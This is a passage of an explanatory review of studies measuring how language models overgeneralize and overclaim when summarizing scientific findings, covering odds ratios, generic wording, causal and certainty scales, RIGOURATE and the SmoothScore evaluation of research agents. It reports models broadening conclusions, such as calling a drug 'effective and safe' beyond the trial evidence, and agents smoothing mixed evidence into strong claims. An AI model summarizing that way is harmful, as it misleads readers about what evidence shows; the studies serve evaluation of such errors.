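Newer models tended to do worse. The count rose from 51 to 89 between the two LLaMA models, which is the cleanest comparison because the researchers tested both through the same kind of interface at the same temperature. For the GPT models, it rose from 34 to 50 to 65, then fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5. It also rose with each Claude model, from 19 to 31 to 40, although Peters and Chin-Yee describe Claude's results as consistent across versions. The GPT and Claude comparisons are less clean because the older figures come from the API and the newer ones from chat websites with unknown settings.

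Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings may reward confident, widely applicable answers over careful ones. Fine-tuning may also have disrupted skills the models had learned earlier. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither.

The results are very weak evidence about fields other than medicine. Of all 200 abstracts, 108 were already generalized. Subtracting the 20 medical ones leaves 88 of the 100 from other sciences. A summary could broaden only the other 12, so the models were almost bound to look faithful here. By the same subtraction, GPT-4 Turbo produced 91 generalized summaries of these 100 abstracts with the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo 88, Claude 2 86 and LLaMA 2 83.

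### Why an odds ratio near five is not five times the rate

The researchers used the 100 full articles to compare the models with human writers. The model-written summaries were significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalized conclusions, but the human-written *NEJM Journal Watch* summaries were not. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the model-written summaries as in the human-written ones (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

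Odds are the number of cases in which something happens divided by the number in which it does not. If 20 of 100 summaries are generalized, the rate is 20% and the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, which is a rate of 55%. The odds are nearly five times as high, but the rate is only 2.7 times as high. The gap between the two ratios depends on the starting rate:

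| Rate in human summaries | Rate in model summaries if the odds ratio is 4.85 | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.1 |
| 20% | 55% | 2.7 |
| 40% | 76% | 1.9 |
| 60% | 88% | 1.5 |

An odds ratio is close to a ratio of rates only when the event is rare, and generalized conclusions are not rare. If the expert summaries generalized about as often as the medical abstracts did, the 20% row is the closest guide, and the interval would correspond to a model rate between 43% and 66%. This conversion is approximate because the regression compares summaries of the same article, not overall rates.

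LLaMA 3.3 is an extreme example, with a count that rose from 20 to 89, or 4.45 times the original rate, and an odds ratio of 39. Peters and Chin-Yee write that its tendency to generalize increased "39 times", which can't refer to the rate, since 39 times 20% would be 780%. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* likewise misread an odds ratio when it reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were "five times more likely" than human experts to oversimplify findings. The human comparison also included no LLaMA model.

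The pooled figure also combines very different results. Relative to the human summaries, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through the programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Four of the six batches of 100 summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, so the average depends heavily on one older model. The pool included no Claude model, which might well have narrowed the gap. The human writers were also unusual because they were experts writing for experts. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate, might generalize more.

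### Is a present-tense verb an error?

Scientists often write sentences like "statins reduce cardiovascular events." If that is how people normally report results, the coders may have counted a convention as a mistake.

Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that abstracts are among the most cautious and compressed parts of a paper, so almost any rewording will look broader. He adds that a paper's discussion section often generalizes much further, and that readers expect a summary to do some of that interpretation. He concludes that the study measures fidelity to a text and can't distinguish exaggeration from ordinary scientific inference.

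Two examples that the paper lists under past to present tense give this objection some support. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and the ChatGPT-3.5 summary stated that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would call that an exaggeration. Another abstract reported that healthier habits and other favourable factors were "associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o's summary stated that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which turns an association into a cause.

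LLaMA 3.3 made the more worrying kind of change in its summary of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. It called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The abstract had reported only that, in patients with specified background treatment, two particular weekly doses improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks and had no effect on body mass index. The totals don't show how many of the overgeneralizations are like this one and how many are like the coffee one.

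The objection has weaknesses. Grawitch writes that the reference point was the abstract rather than the discussion, but the researchers also compared 600 summaries with full articles and found an odds ratio of 6.72. Expert writers summarized the same articles without a significant increase in generalized conclusions, so a summary doesn't have to broaden its source. Part of that result may reflect house style, since Peters and Chin-Yee note that leading medical journals often prefer the past tense. Broadening conclusions also isn't necessarily sound just because it's common. Peters, Krauss and Braganza suspect that scientists' generalization bias is one reason many published findings fail to replicate.

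Peters and Chin-Yee concede that generics and present-tense claims can be warranted and useful. But Utrecht University's press release about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, stated that the models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That is an overclaim, because a conclusion can be broader than its source and still be accurate.

### How people and models read generics

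Whether the wording matters depends partly on how readers understand it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this with 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, including 136 psychologists and 65 biomedical researchers. They also ran the survey 50 times each with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

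Participants read 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent articles, half from psychology and half from biomedicine. Each conclusion had a generic version, a past-tense version and a hedged version, which used "might" or "the study suggests that". Each participant saw six conclusions in each version, assigned at random. They rated each conclusion from 1 to 5 on how widely it applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

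Across all groups, readers rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than the generics on how widely they applied, and the hedged versions 0.30 points lower. The wording therefore affects how broadly readers interpret a claim, although the differences are small on a five-point scale. Readers also rated past-tense claims slightly more credible than generics, by 0.05 points, so writers can use the past tense without losing readers' trust.

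The groups differed as well. These are the ratings of generic conclusions relative to those of laypeople:

| Group | How widely the generic applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Psychologists and biomedical researchers distinguished generics from past-tense claims more sharply than laypeople did, and Peters and colleagues conclude that experts in these fields are especially alert to overgeneralization. This seems to count against one defence of generics in scientific writing, which is that specialists understand the unstated limits, so "statins reduce cardiovascular events" means much the same to them as a carefully qualified sentence. If it did, specialists should rate the different versions similarly.

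Tense mattered much less for laypeople, however. Peters and colleagues report each group's drop only relative to that of laypeople, but the overall average and the group sizes allow a rough estimate. The drop from generic to past tense is about a quarter of a point for laypeople, 0.7 points for psychologists, and almost nothing for the two models. The researchers warn that the past tense may do little to stop lay readers from overgeneralizing. A change from "lowered" to "lowers" may therefore matter less to the public than Peters and Chin-Yee's coding implies.

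Another weakness of the earlier study's coding is that it grouped hedged claims such as "the study suggests that drug X lowers blood pressure" with bare ones such as "drug X lowers blood pressure". Participants rated hedged claims as almost as narrow as past-tense ones, so some of the summaries coded as generalized probably struck readers as fairly cautious.

In a final question, participants chose the best way to report a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Among the people who made a choice, 64% preferred "this study suggests that", 16% the past tense and only 6% the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 26 of 50 runs, and one of its answers gave the reason that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek-V3.1 chose it in only 2 of 50. The 88 generalized abstracts show that scientists often use present-tense claims, so the bare generic may be normal in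 practice even though few people choose it when they think about the wording.

The study answers part of the objection. Rewriting a past-tense result as a generic changes the claim readers receive, particularly expert readers, so recording the change is reasonable. The study can't settle whether the broader claim is wrong. The ratings are also ambiguous, because a participant who rates a generic highly may believe the finding applies to everyone or may only recognise that this is what the sentence means. Participants saw each sentence without its article, all came from Western countries, and the survey covered only two fields.

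The models' ratings require even more caution, because fifty runs of one model are not equivalent to fifty people and a rating is not necessarily a belief. Peters and colleagues suggest that models may write so many generics because they associate generics with broad and credible findings. The ratings are consistent with that idea, but the researchers did not compare the ratings with summaries by the same models.

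### Later models and other fields

The rates for the ten models are not a reliable guide to current models, because the newest systems in the study date from early 2025 and the differences between versions were large.

A limited search found no repeat of the full hand coding with models released in 2026. Grawitch reports an informal check in which he gave ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the three prompts and Peters and Chin-Yee's own article. The same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear. He calls this anecdotal, and the article's repeated warnings about overgeneralization may also have steered the models away from it.

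Evidence from other fields is similarly limited. *The summary that ate the caveat* mentions a March 2026 test in which Ross had ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Microsoft 365 Copilot summarize a historical text. The test reportedly found a familiar pattern of omissions, but it has not been peer reviewed, and omitting something is not the same as broadening a conclusion. A larger evaluation, *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), covers several scientific fields and counts overclaiming as an error type. It found no dedicated metric for overclaiming, so it measured only certainty, not scope, partly with a tool that scores how certain each sentence sounds.

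## Rating claim strength and certainty on a scale

A yes-or-no code treats all overclaims as equal, so a summary that changes "may lower" to "lowers" gets the same mark as one that changes "is linked to" to "cures". Raters can instead score the source and the summary on the same scale and subtract the source's score from the summary's. The summary overclaims if the difference is positive and underclaims if it is negative. A larger difference in either direction means, at least roughly, a worse error.

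### Four levels of causal claim

Several studies of health news have used a four-level scale for how directly a sentence claims that one thing causes another:

| Level | Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relation | Drug X is not linked to blood pressure. |
| 1 | Correlation | Drug X is linked to lower blood pressure. |
| 2 | Conditional cause | Drug X may lower blood pressure. |
| 3 | Direct cause | Drug X lowers blood pressure. |

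Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, used the four-level scale to test whether software could detect exaggeration. They took the finer expert codes that Sumner, Bratton and their colleagues had given to journal articles and press releases, and merged them into the four levels. This produced 663 pairs of an abstract and a press release. The release's claim was stronger than the abstract's in 144 pairs (22%), equally strong in 406 (61%) and weaker in 113 (17%).

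The stronger and weaker claims nearly cancel out in the average, as Claude 2's broadened and narrowed conclusions did. If every change had been exactly one level, the average gap would have been 0.05 levels, even though 39% of the releases changed the claim's strength.

A grader could also read both texts together and judge directly whether one exaggerates the other. Wright and Augenstein compared this approach with rating each text separately, using the same small set of labelled examples. Their best method had an F1 score of 47% when it judged pairs directly and 57% when it rated texts separately. They acknowledge that the comparison favours separate ratings, because the correct answers were derived by comparing levels. A classifier could also assign the wrong levels and still correctly identify which text makes the stronger claim. The models date from 2021, so this is weak evidence about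 how to instruct a current one. The hardest pairs were those in which one text made a direct causal claim and the other a conditional one, such as "lowers" and "may lower".

The scale also misses many errors. The trial of drug X supports "may lower", which is level 2. The summary that drops the hedge correctly gets a gap of +1. But the summary that widens the scope to all adults with hypertension and the "too weak" summary, which says that drug X "might have some effect", both stay at level 2 and get a gap of zero. Similarly, a summary that changed "the trial found no clear effect" to "drug X has no effect" would probably stay at level 0, although it overclaims badly.

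### How an average near zero can hide both errors

Suppose a model summarizes ten studies, and each summary contains one causal claim.

| Claim | Source | Summary | Levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walking was linked to fewer strokes | Walking prevents strokes | 1 → 3 | +2 |
| 2 | Drug X may lower blood pressure | Drug X lowers blood pressure | 2 → 3 | +1 |
| 3 | Poor sleep was linked to weight gain | Poor sleep may cause weight gain | 1 → 2 | +1 |
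| 4 | Balance training reduced falls | Balance training was linked to fewer falls | 3 → 1 | −2 |
| 5 | The vaccine prevented infections | The vaccine may prevent infections | 3 → 2 | −1 |
| 6 to 10 | Five other findings | Same level as the source | No change | 0 each |

The positive and negative gaps mostly cancel. They add up to +1, so the mean signed gap is only 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1 levels, even though half of the claims have the wrong strength. The overclaiming rate per claim is 3 in 10, or 30%, and the underclaiming rate is 2 in 10, or 20%.

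A model that made only the mistake in claim 2 would have the same mean of 0.1, with an overclaiming rate of 10% and no underclaiming. The average gap ignoring signs does separate the two models, at 0.7 levels for the first and 0.1 for the second. But it doesn't show which way the errors go, so it is better to publish the overclaiming and underclaiming rates alongside the mean.

The rates are also safer because the scale is ordinal, meaning its levels are ordered but the distances between them are unknown. Nobody has shown that the step from "is linked to" to "may cause" is as large as the step from "may cause" to "causes". Numbering the levels 0, 1, 3 and 4 would be just as defensible, but it would double the mean in this example to 0.2 while leaving both rates unchanged.

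Random rating errors affect the rates too, because every gap combines errors from two ratings. Suppose all the summaries match their sources, and each rating is correct 80% of the time, one level too high 10% of the time and one level too low 10% of the time. The two ratings will be equal in only 66% of pairs (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). The researcher will measure overclaiming and underclaiming rates of 17% each, even though both true rates are zero. One easy check is to include some pairs in which the summary repeats the source's claim word for word, since any gap there must come from the raters.

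### Rating certainty separately from causation

Level 2 of the causal scale mixes two properties, because "may cause" is more causal than "is linked to" but less certain. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a paper reported that fathers' conversations about weight were correlated with dieting and unhealthy weight control in adolescents. A report for the public claimed that talking to kids about their weight could cause eating disorders. The report turned correlation into causation and generalized from fathers to all parents, but it was less certain than the paper. The four-level scale would record a gap of +1, which doesn't reflect the added caution.

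In pilot studies, Wührl and colleagues had raters judge every property at once, and agreement was very low. They therefore had people with degrees in the relevant fields rate causality and certainty as separate tasks. These raters judged 800 pairs, each consisting of a finding from a paper and a version of it from a news story or tweet.

On a four-point certainty scale, the ratings of 60% of the findings changed. Certainty rose in about 33% of the pairs, so it must have fallen in about 27%. Most changes were by one point. When the researchers merged the scale into "certain" and "uncertain", only 15% of certain findings became uncertain and 13% of uncertain ones became certain.

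Some of these changes are probably noise. Cohen's kappa for certainty was only 0.20, and raters who disagree that much would give different scores to many pairs with identical wording. The researchers combined the ratings with a method that gives more weight to reliable raters, which should help, though how much is unclear. For generality, raters saw both versions and chose the more general one, which avoids subtracting one noisy rating from another. They chose the public version in 43% of the pairs from news stories and 67% of those from tweets, but kappa was again only 0.20.

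Pei and Jurgens (2021) had earlier reached higher agreement with a six-point certainty scale in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*. Their annotators scored 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic similar to kappa. Pei and Jurgens trained the annotators for an hour, kept only those who agreed well with a reference set, and put them through four rounds of practice and discussion. Alpha and kappa aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that training is worth the effort.

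Their results also show that counting hedges is a limited way to measure certainty. The number of hedges in a sentence correlated with its certainty rating at only 0.55, so it accounts for about 30% of the variation in ratings. For example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" is clearly uncertain but contains no word from their list of hedges. This is another reason to be cautious in interpreting the falling number of hedges in machine-learning abstracts.

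Besides the overall rating, Pei and Jurgens had annotators mark whether a sentence was certain or uncertain about six aspects of a finding:

- **Number:** a quantity, as in "approximately 250 people".
- **Extent:** a proportion or the size of a change, as in "mainly" or "moderate".
- **Probability:** whether something happens or is related to something else, as in "possibly".
- **Condition:** a circumstance on which the finding depends.
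- **Framing:** the writer's own stance, as in "we suspect" or "we conclude".
- **Suggestion:** what people should do next.

They then trained a model on these annotations and applied it to 6,586 findings that appeared in both an abstract and a news story. The news versions were less certain on average, which seems to contradict the usual view that journalists exaggerate. This may be partly because journalists write "roughly" in place of an exact figure. Rounding a number this way lowers an overall certainty rating, but it doesn't stop a reader from mistaking a correlation for a cause. A story can therefore be rated less certain than the abstract and still exaggerate its main finding.

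### Six questions about certainty

An overall rating leaves raters to decide what certainty means, whereas a checklist gives them specific things to look for. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) wanted a grader they could train on English examples and use in other languages. They had a language model write 30 questions about whether a summary is faithful to its source, in five groups of six. One group, "certainty calibration", covers dropped hedges. The table paraphrases that group's questions and applies them to two of the summaries of drug X.

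| Question | "Drug X lowers systolic pressure…" | "Drug X might have some effect…" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary present a tentative claim as definite? | Yes | No |
| Does it add confidence or precision that the source lacks? | Arguably | No |
| Does it report likelihoods accurately? | No | Arguably not |
| Does it omit hedges such as "may"? | Yes | No |
| How far does it keep the source's attribution of claims to particular people or studies? | Not at all | Not at all |
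| Does it turn a preliminary finding into an established fact? | Yes | No |

The checklist describes overclaims well, but the "too weak" summary loses points for its weakness only on the question about likelihoods. To count underclaiming, an evaluator would need to add questions, such as whether the summary adds hedges or drops the direction of an effect.

Most of the questions are phrased as yes-or-no questions, but the grader scores each one from 0 to 10, where 10 means completely faithful. This could confuse a grader, because "yes" is a bad answer to the question about omitting hedges and a good answer to the one about likelihoods. A grader that gave 10 for an emphatic "yes" would give a high score for omitting hedges when it should give a low one.

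The researchers average the six scores in each group. A small neural network, trained on English summaries labelled by people, then uses the five averages to classify the summary as faithful or unfaithful. Averaging can dilute an error, since a summary that scores 0 on one question and 10 on the other five still averages 8.3 for that group. But the four groups other than certainty also each have a question about presenting uncertainty as fact, so a missing hedge can lower all five averages. This makes it hard to treat the certainty average as a separate measurement.

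With the largest Qwen3 model as the grader, the method averaged 74.9% balanced accuracy on news summaries in eight languages other than English. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful summaries. A plain prompt reached 70.1% and the best competing method 72.0%. Scoring one group of questions at a time was about one point better than scoring all 30 together. Sheth and colleagues don't report accuracy for the certainty questions alone, so their results support checklists in general but don't show that these six questions detect missing hedges.

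### How *RIGOURATE* scores overstatement

*RIGOURATE* scores claims on a continuous scale from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). A grader compares each claim directly with the evidence instead of subtracting one score from another.

The researchers collected 872 papers, 659 submitted to ICLR and 213 to NeurIPS. To reduce the effect of disagreements between peer reviewers, they used only papers that all the reviewers had given the same overall score. Eight language models then voted on which sentences in the abstracts and introductions stated the authors' own contributions, which produced 10,641 claims. For each claim, the models also selected supporting evidence from the rest of the paper, and five of the eight could read figures and tables as images. Manual checks found that more than 98% of 200 sampled sentences and 91% of 100 sampled claim–evidence pairs were correct.

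The instructions asked for evidence that supports the claim, so the grader might never see a sentence in the discussion that limits the result. Such a sentence is often the most useful one for spotting an overclaim.

Each model scored each claim using only the paper's evidence, then again with each peer review added as context. The idea was that reviewers often point out missing experiments and excessive generalization. The training set contains about 25 scores per claim, while the validation and test sets use each claim's average score.

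Adding a review raised the scores by 0.028 on average. About 51% of scores rose, 33% fell and 16% stayed the same. Of the scores that started below 0.3, 73% rose, and of those that started above 0.7, 79% fell. The paper presents this pattern as calibration. We would also expect it from random variation, since an unusually low first score tends to be followed by a higher one, and an unusually high one by a lower one. The models agreed with each other more after reading the reviews, but reading the same text might have that effect even if the text was wrong.

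The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on these scores. They measured success with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when a model's scores match the reference scores exactly and falls when the model's scores are scattered or consistently too high or too low.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on text | Fine-tuned on text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.323 | 0.529 | 0.578 |
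| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.106 | 0.418 | 0.479 |
| LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B | 0.088 | 0.230 | 0.317 |

The best models without fine-tuning, GPT-5-mini and Ovis2-34B, reached 0.493. The fine-tuned Qwen model did better than both, and its scores were off by 0.153 on average. However, the correct answers in this test were the average scores of the eight annotating models, so the results show that a small model can learn to imitate that panel, but not whether it agrees with people.

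A small case study illustrates what the score responds to. The researchers took a claim from a paper about how language models represent sentences and wrote variants of it without changing the evidence. The fine-tuned Qwen model gave 0.85 to a version that began "We formally prove", 0.6 to one that reported a "consistent" movement, and 0.1 to one that said the observations "suggest" several dynamics, including this movement. The order is sensible, but the study covers only one claim, and the researchers chose the variants themselves.

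They also checked the wording of the claims against the aspects defined by Pei and Jurgens. Claims with higher overstatement scores expressed more certainty about probability ("guaranteed"), extent ("fully") and numbers, but used words such as "show" and "demonstrate" slightly less often. A count of assertive words such as "demonstrate" could therefore miss language that this panel considers overstated.

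### What an agreement of 0.62 permits

The evidence that the scores match human judgment comes from two PhD-level evaluators. Each rated 30 claims, presented with their evidence, on a scale from 1 (well stated) to 5 (clearly overstated). The researchers divided the model scores into five equal bands and compared them with the human ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.62.

Alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement we would expect if their ratings were paired at random:

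alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 0.62 means the observed disagreement was 38% of the chance level. It doesn't mean the raters agreed on 62% of the claims. The ordinal version used here takes account of distance, so ratings of 1 and 5 count as a much larger disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2. Ordinary Cohen's kappa counts both disagreements equally, which is partly why it tends to look low on rating scales.

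We can convert 0.62 into a typical difference between two ratings. If the ratings are spread evenly over the five points, two ratings paired at random have an average squared difference of 4. Taking 38% (1 − 0.62) of that gives about 1.5, and the square root gives a typical difference of about 1.2 points, or roughly 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. This is an approximation, because the actual ratings may have been spread unevenly.

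Agreement at this level is enough to distinguish a claim scored 0.1 from one scored 0.85. It can also support comparisons between averages over hundreds of claims, provided the grader's errors don't favour one group. It is not enough to rank two claims scored 0.5 and 0.6, or to tell an author that a particular sentence overclaims. An overclaiming rate based on a cut-off, such as the share of claims above 0.5, is also risky because claims near the cut-off could easily fall on either side.

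The figure is uncertain because it comes from few claims. An ordinary correlation of 0.62 measured on 30 items would have a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.80, and the uncertainty about alpha is probably similar. The paper also doesn't report how well the two evaluators agreed with each other. If they often disagreed, 0.62 may be close to the best any grader could achieve, but if they nearly always agreed, the models have plenty of room to improve.

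*RIGOURATE* reports much higher alphas for the earlier steps, including at least 0.98 for identifying the authors' own claims. These figures compare the vote of all eight models with the vote of seven of them, so high values were almost guaranteed. They show that no single model dominated the vote, but not that the vote was correct, because all eight models could make the same mistake.

### From human-written papers to model-written summaries

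*RIGOURATE* scores claims in human-written papers. It reports no results for model-written text, so using it on summaries requires several assumptions.

The system's grader must recognise the kinds of overclaim that models produce. It learned from machine-learning papers, where a typical overclaim might be "formally prove". A summary of a clinical trial is more likely to drop "mild" or "aged 60 to 75", and the results don't show that the grader would detect such omissions. The researchers say the system may need adapting for other fields.

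The grader also needs the right evidence. After fine-tuning, the best retrieval model's top 20 results contained 48% of the supporting passages, up from 41%. The figure is low partly because the test claims had about 23 supporting items each, so 20 results often couldn't include them all. A grader that relied on these results would still often have incomplete evidence.

The scoring instructions also treat too few experiments and missing details as reasons for a higher overstatement score. This makes sense when authors describe their own work, but a model's faithful summary of a weak study could get a high score for a problem the model did not create. One solution is to score the paper's conclusion and the summary's conclusion against the same evidence, then subtract the paper's score from the summary's. The difference would be a better estimate of how much overstatement the model added.

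Subtraction would also reduce errors caused by the subject matter. Thelwall noted that GPT-OSS 120B might have judged an article's certainty by its topic instead of its wording. A paper and its summary share a topic, so this error should mostly cancel out. But a grader that relies too heavily on the topic may give both texts nearly the same score and miss a real change in wording.

A score of 0.4 must mean the same thing for a summary as for a paper. The instructions describe the two ends of the scale but give little guidance about the middle, whereas the five-point rubric in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* bases each score on the repair a claim needs. Graders might also be more lenient towards text that resembles their own writing.

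The most direct test of these assumptions is to have at least two people rate a sample of model-written claims from the intended field. The sample should be much larger than 30, and the researchers should report how well the raters agree with each other and with the grader. The ratings should also cover underclaims, which *RIGOURATE*'s scale can't record. The same ratings can later help correct an overclaiming rate for the grader's errors.

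## Scoring conclusions drawn from many sources

Hand codes and rating scales work well when a coder can compare a summary with one paper. Research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, often draw one conclusion from dozens of documents. None of the documents states that conclusion, so the coder has no original sentence to compare it with.

### How a well-cited report can overclaim

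Suppose an agent's report on drug X cites three trials. In the first, blood pressure fell by 6 mmHg in adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension. The second found a similar fall in the same age group, but a smaller one in patients with kidney disease. The third found no clear effect in adults under 50. The report describes each trial accurately and then concludes, "Drug X is an effective treatment for high blood pressure."

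All three descriptions would pass a citation check. The conclusion would probably pass too if the agent cited the first two trials for it, because blood pressure fell in both. We can detect the overclaim only by comparing the conclusion with all three trials together.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* counts a claim as smoothed if it is a conclusion drawn from combined evidence, some of that evidence supports at least part of it, and the claim as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

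In one of the study's examples, GPT-5.6 Luna had to pick the more promising of two designs for models that handle both text and images. It chose the design that turns images into tokens, the small units in which language models process text, over designs based on diffusion, the method behind many image generators. The Emu3 paper supports this choice because people rated images from Emu3, a token-based model, above those from SDXL, a diffusion model. But the paper also reports that SDXL did better on the GenEval benchmark, and other cited papers found that diffusion or hybrid designs could scale better. Checking that Emu3 is cited accurately therefore can't show whether the overall verdict is fair.

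### The five steps of SmoothScore

The study's scoring method, SmoothScore, uses two OpenAI models. GPT-5-mini carries out the first four steps, and GPT-5 gives the final score.

1. GPT-5-mini extracts the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, in the report's own words and with any nearby hedges.
2. A support agent reads every cited document for findings that back each conclusion. A skeptic agent reads the same documents for findings that contradict or limit it. Both copy out exact quotes and rate their strength.
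3. GPT-5-mini lists the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as cost or performance on a type of task, and merges duplicates.
4. It files each quote under the aspect that the quote discusses, so that evidence for and against the same point sits together.
5. GPT-5 reads the question, the conclusion and the sorted evidence, and scores the conclusion from 1 to 5.

The first step can introduce errors. The extractor must strip attributions such as "according to" and "studies show". If a report said "One small trial found that drug X lowered blood pressure", an extractor might return only "drug X lowered blood pressure", which is a stronger claim. GPT-5 also never receives the full report, so a caveat several paragraphs after the conclusion won't count, although a reader might well notice it.

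Each score corresponds to the smallest change that would make the claim faithful to the evidence. The claims in this table are invented and use the three trials of drug X.

| Score | Smallest adequate repair | Example claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: reasonable compression | None | Drug X lowered blood pressure in older adults with mild hypertension but had no clear effect in younger adults. | It keeps the important difference |
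| 2: minor nuance lost | Add a caveat | Drug X lowered blood pressure in older adults with mild hypertension. | The effect was smaller in kidney disease |
| 3: important qualification missing | Revise the scope, strength or comparison | Drug X lowers blood pressure in adults with mild hypertension. | "Adults" should be "older adults" |
| 4: major distortion | Recast the conclusion as narrower or mixed | Drug X is an effective treatment for high blood pressure. | The evidence is mixed across ages and covers only some patients |
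| 5: fundamentally misleading | Replace the conclusion | Drug X prevents strokes. | No trial measured strokes |

The grading instructions also contain a second test, which can give a different score. It compares the evidence against the conclusion with the evidence for it, and according to the instructions, the repair labels "are not the test". Suppose the trial in younger adults had never taken place. The claim about all adults would still need a narrower scope, so it would score 3 on the repair test. But no evidence would count against it, so the second test would seem to allow a score of 1. Scores may therefore be unreliable when a report extends a finding to people nobody has studied.

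### One claim from start to finish

The paper traces one claim through all five steps. The question was whether reinforcement learning would become the main way to improve reasoning models after DeepSeek-R1's release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs, and the rewards are "verifiable" when software can check the answer, as with many math problems. The extracted conclusion was that reinforcement learning, especially with verifiable rewards, "will become a mainstream component of reasoning-model training".

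The support agent found 61 relevant items. One reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this kind of training. The skeptic agent found 77 items. In one, researchers trained a strong reasoning model on only 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning. Another noted that DeepSeek-R1-Zero did less well at writing and at answering general questions.

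GPT-5-mini sorted the evidence under three main aspects: effectiveness, dependence on reliable checking, and practicality. Supporting items outnumbered countervailing ones, by 31 to 9, in only one subdivision, large gains on tasks with objective checks. The other subdivisions had 30 supporting and 68 countervailing items in total. GPT-5 still gave the claim a 2, because the forecast largely held but needed a caveat about where the method works.

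This is partly reassuring, because the score clearly didn't come from counting items. The instructions forbid counting, since several quotes may repeat one finding and the number of quotes found depends on how hard an agent looked.

A score of 1 would also have been defensible. GPT-5's explanation was that the method would not be "universally applicable or singularly dominant", but the claim was only that it would be "a mainstream component". Under the instructions, a claim need not mention exceptions that its wording already allows.

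### Results for seven systems

The researchers scored 5,674 conclusions from 868 reports written by seven systems. Four were general models with web search: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The other three were Google's Gemini Deep Research and two open research agents, DR Tulu and QUEST.

The questions came from four datasets. The researchers used all 65 questions in ResearcherBench, which covers AI research, and all 25 expert-written questions in ScholarQA-CS2. They used only 18 of the 66 English questions in DeepResearch Bench II and 17 of the 101 in ResearchRubrics, keeping those that were open-ended and required a lot of synthesis. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more, the researchers' threshold for calling a conclusion "materially smoothed".

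| System | ResearcherBench | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 32% | 23% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 45% | 52% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 46% | 54% | 58% |
| QUEST | 55% | 64% | 68% | 73% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 69% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 90% | 85% | 92% |

These rates are per concluding claim, so even the best systems probably have a problem in most of their reports. Luna's reports averaged 6.6 extracted conclusions, and about 28% of all its conclusions scored 3 or more, or nearly two per report.

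The systems differ even more in serious errors. About 1% to 4% of Luna's and Sol's conclusions scored 4 or 5, compared with 12% to 23% of QUEST's and 22% to 35% of Gemini's. Scores of 5 were rare except in QUEST's reports, where they reached 7% on DeepResearch Bench II.

The rates probably don't apply to ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions that require synthesis, many of them about AI, and some invite an overclaim. For example, asking which of two methods "appears more promising and why" implies that one is. The researchers noticed more pronounced smoothing on comparative questions like this and on requests for an overview of a topic.

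### Three recurring patterns

The first pattern, unsupported composition, occurs when an agent combines separate findings into a conclusion that nobody tested. One report described three techniques for cutting the cost of running a model and claimed that using them together "ensures" that very large models can stay fast. Each technique can reduce cost in some settings, but each has drawbacks, and the evidence included no test of all three together. GPT-5 scored this claim 3. A medical equivalent would be adding up the effects of drug X, exercise and a low-salt diet from three separate trials and promising patients the total benefit.

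Scope expansion is overgeneralization across many documents. In one example, which scored 4, a report claimed that models based on self-attention, the mechanism used in most language models, need substantially fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. The evidence showed strong performance with less training compute in particular comparisons, but these models often have as many parameters as other models and can overfit more when data is scarce.

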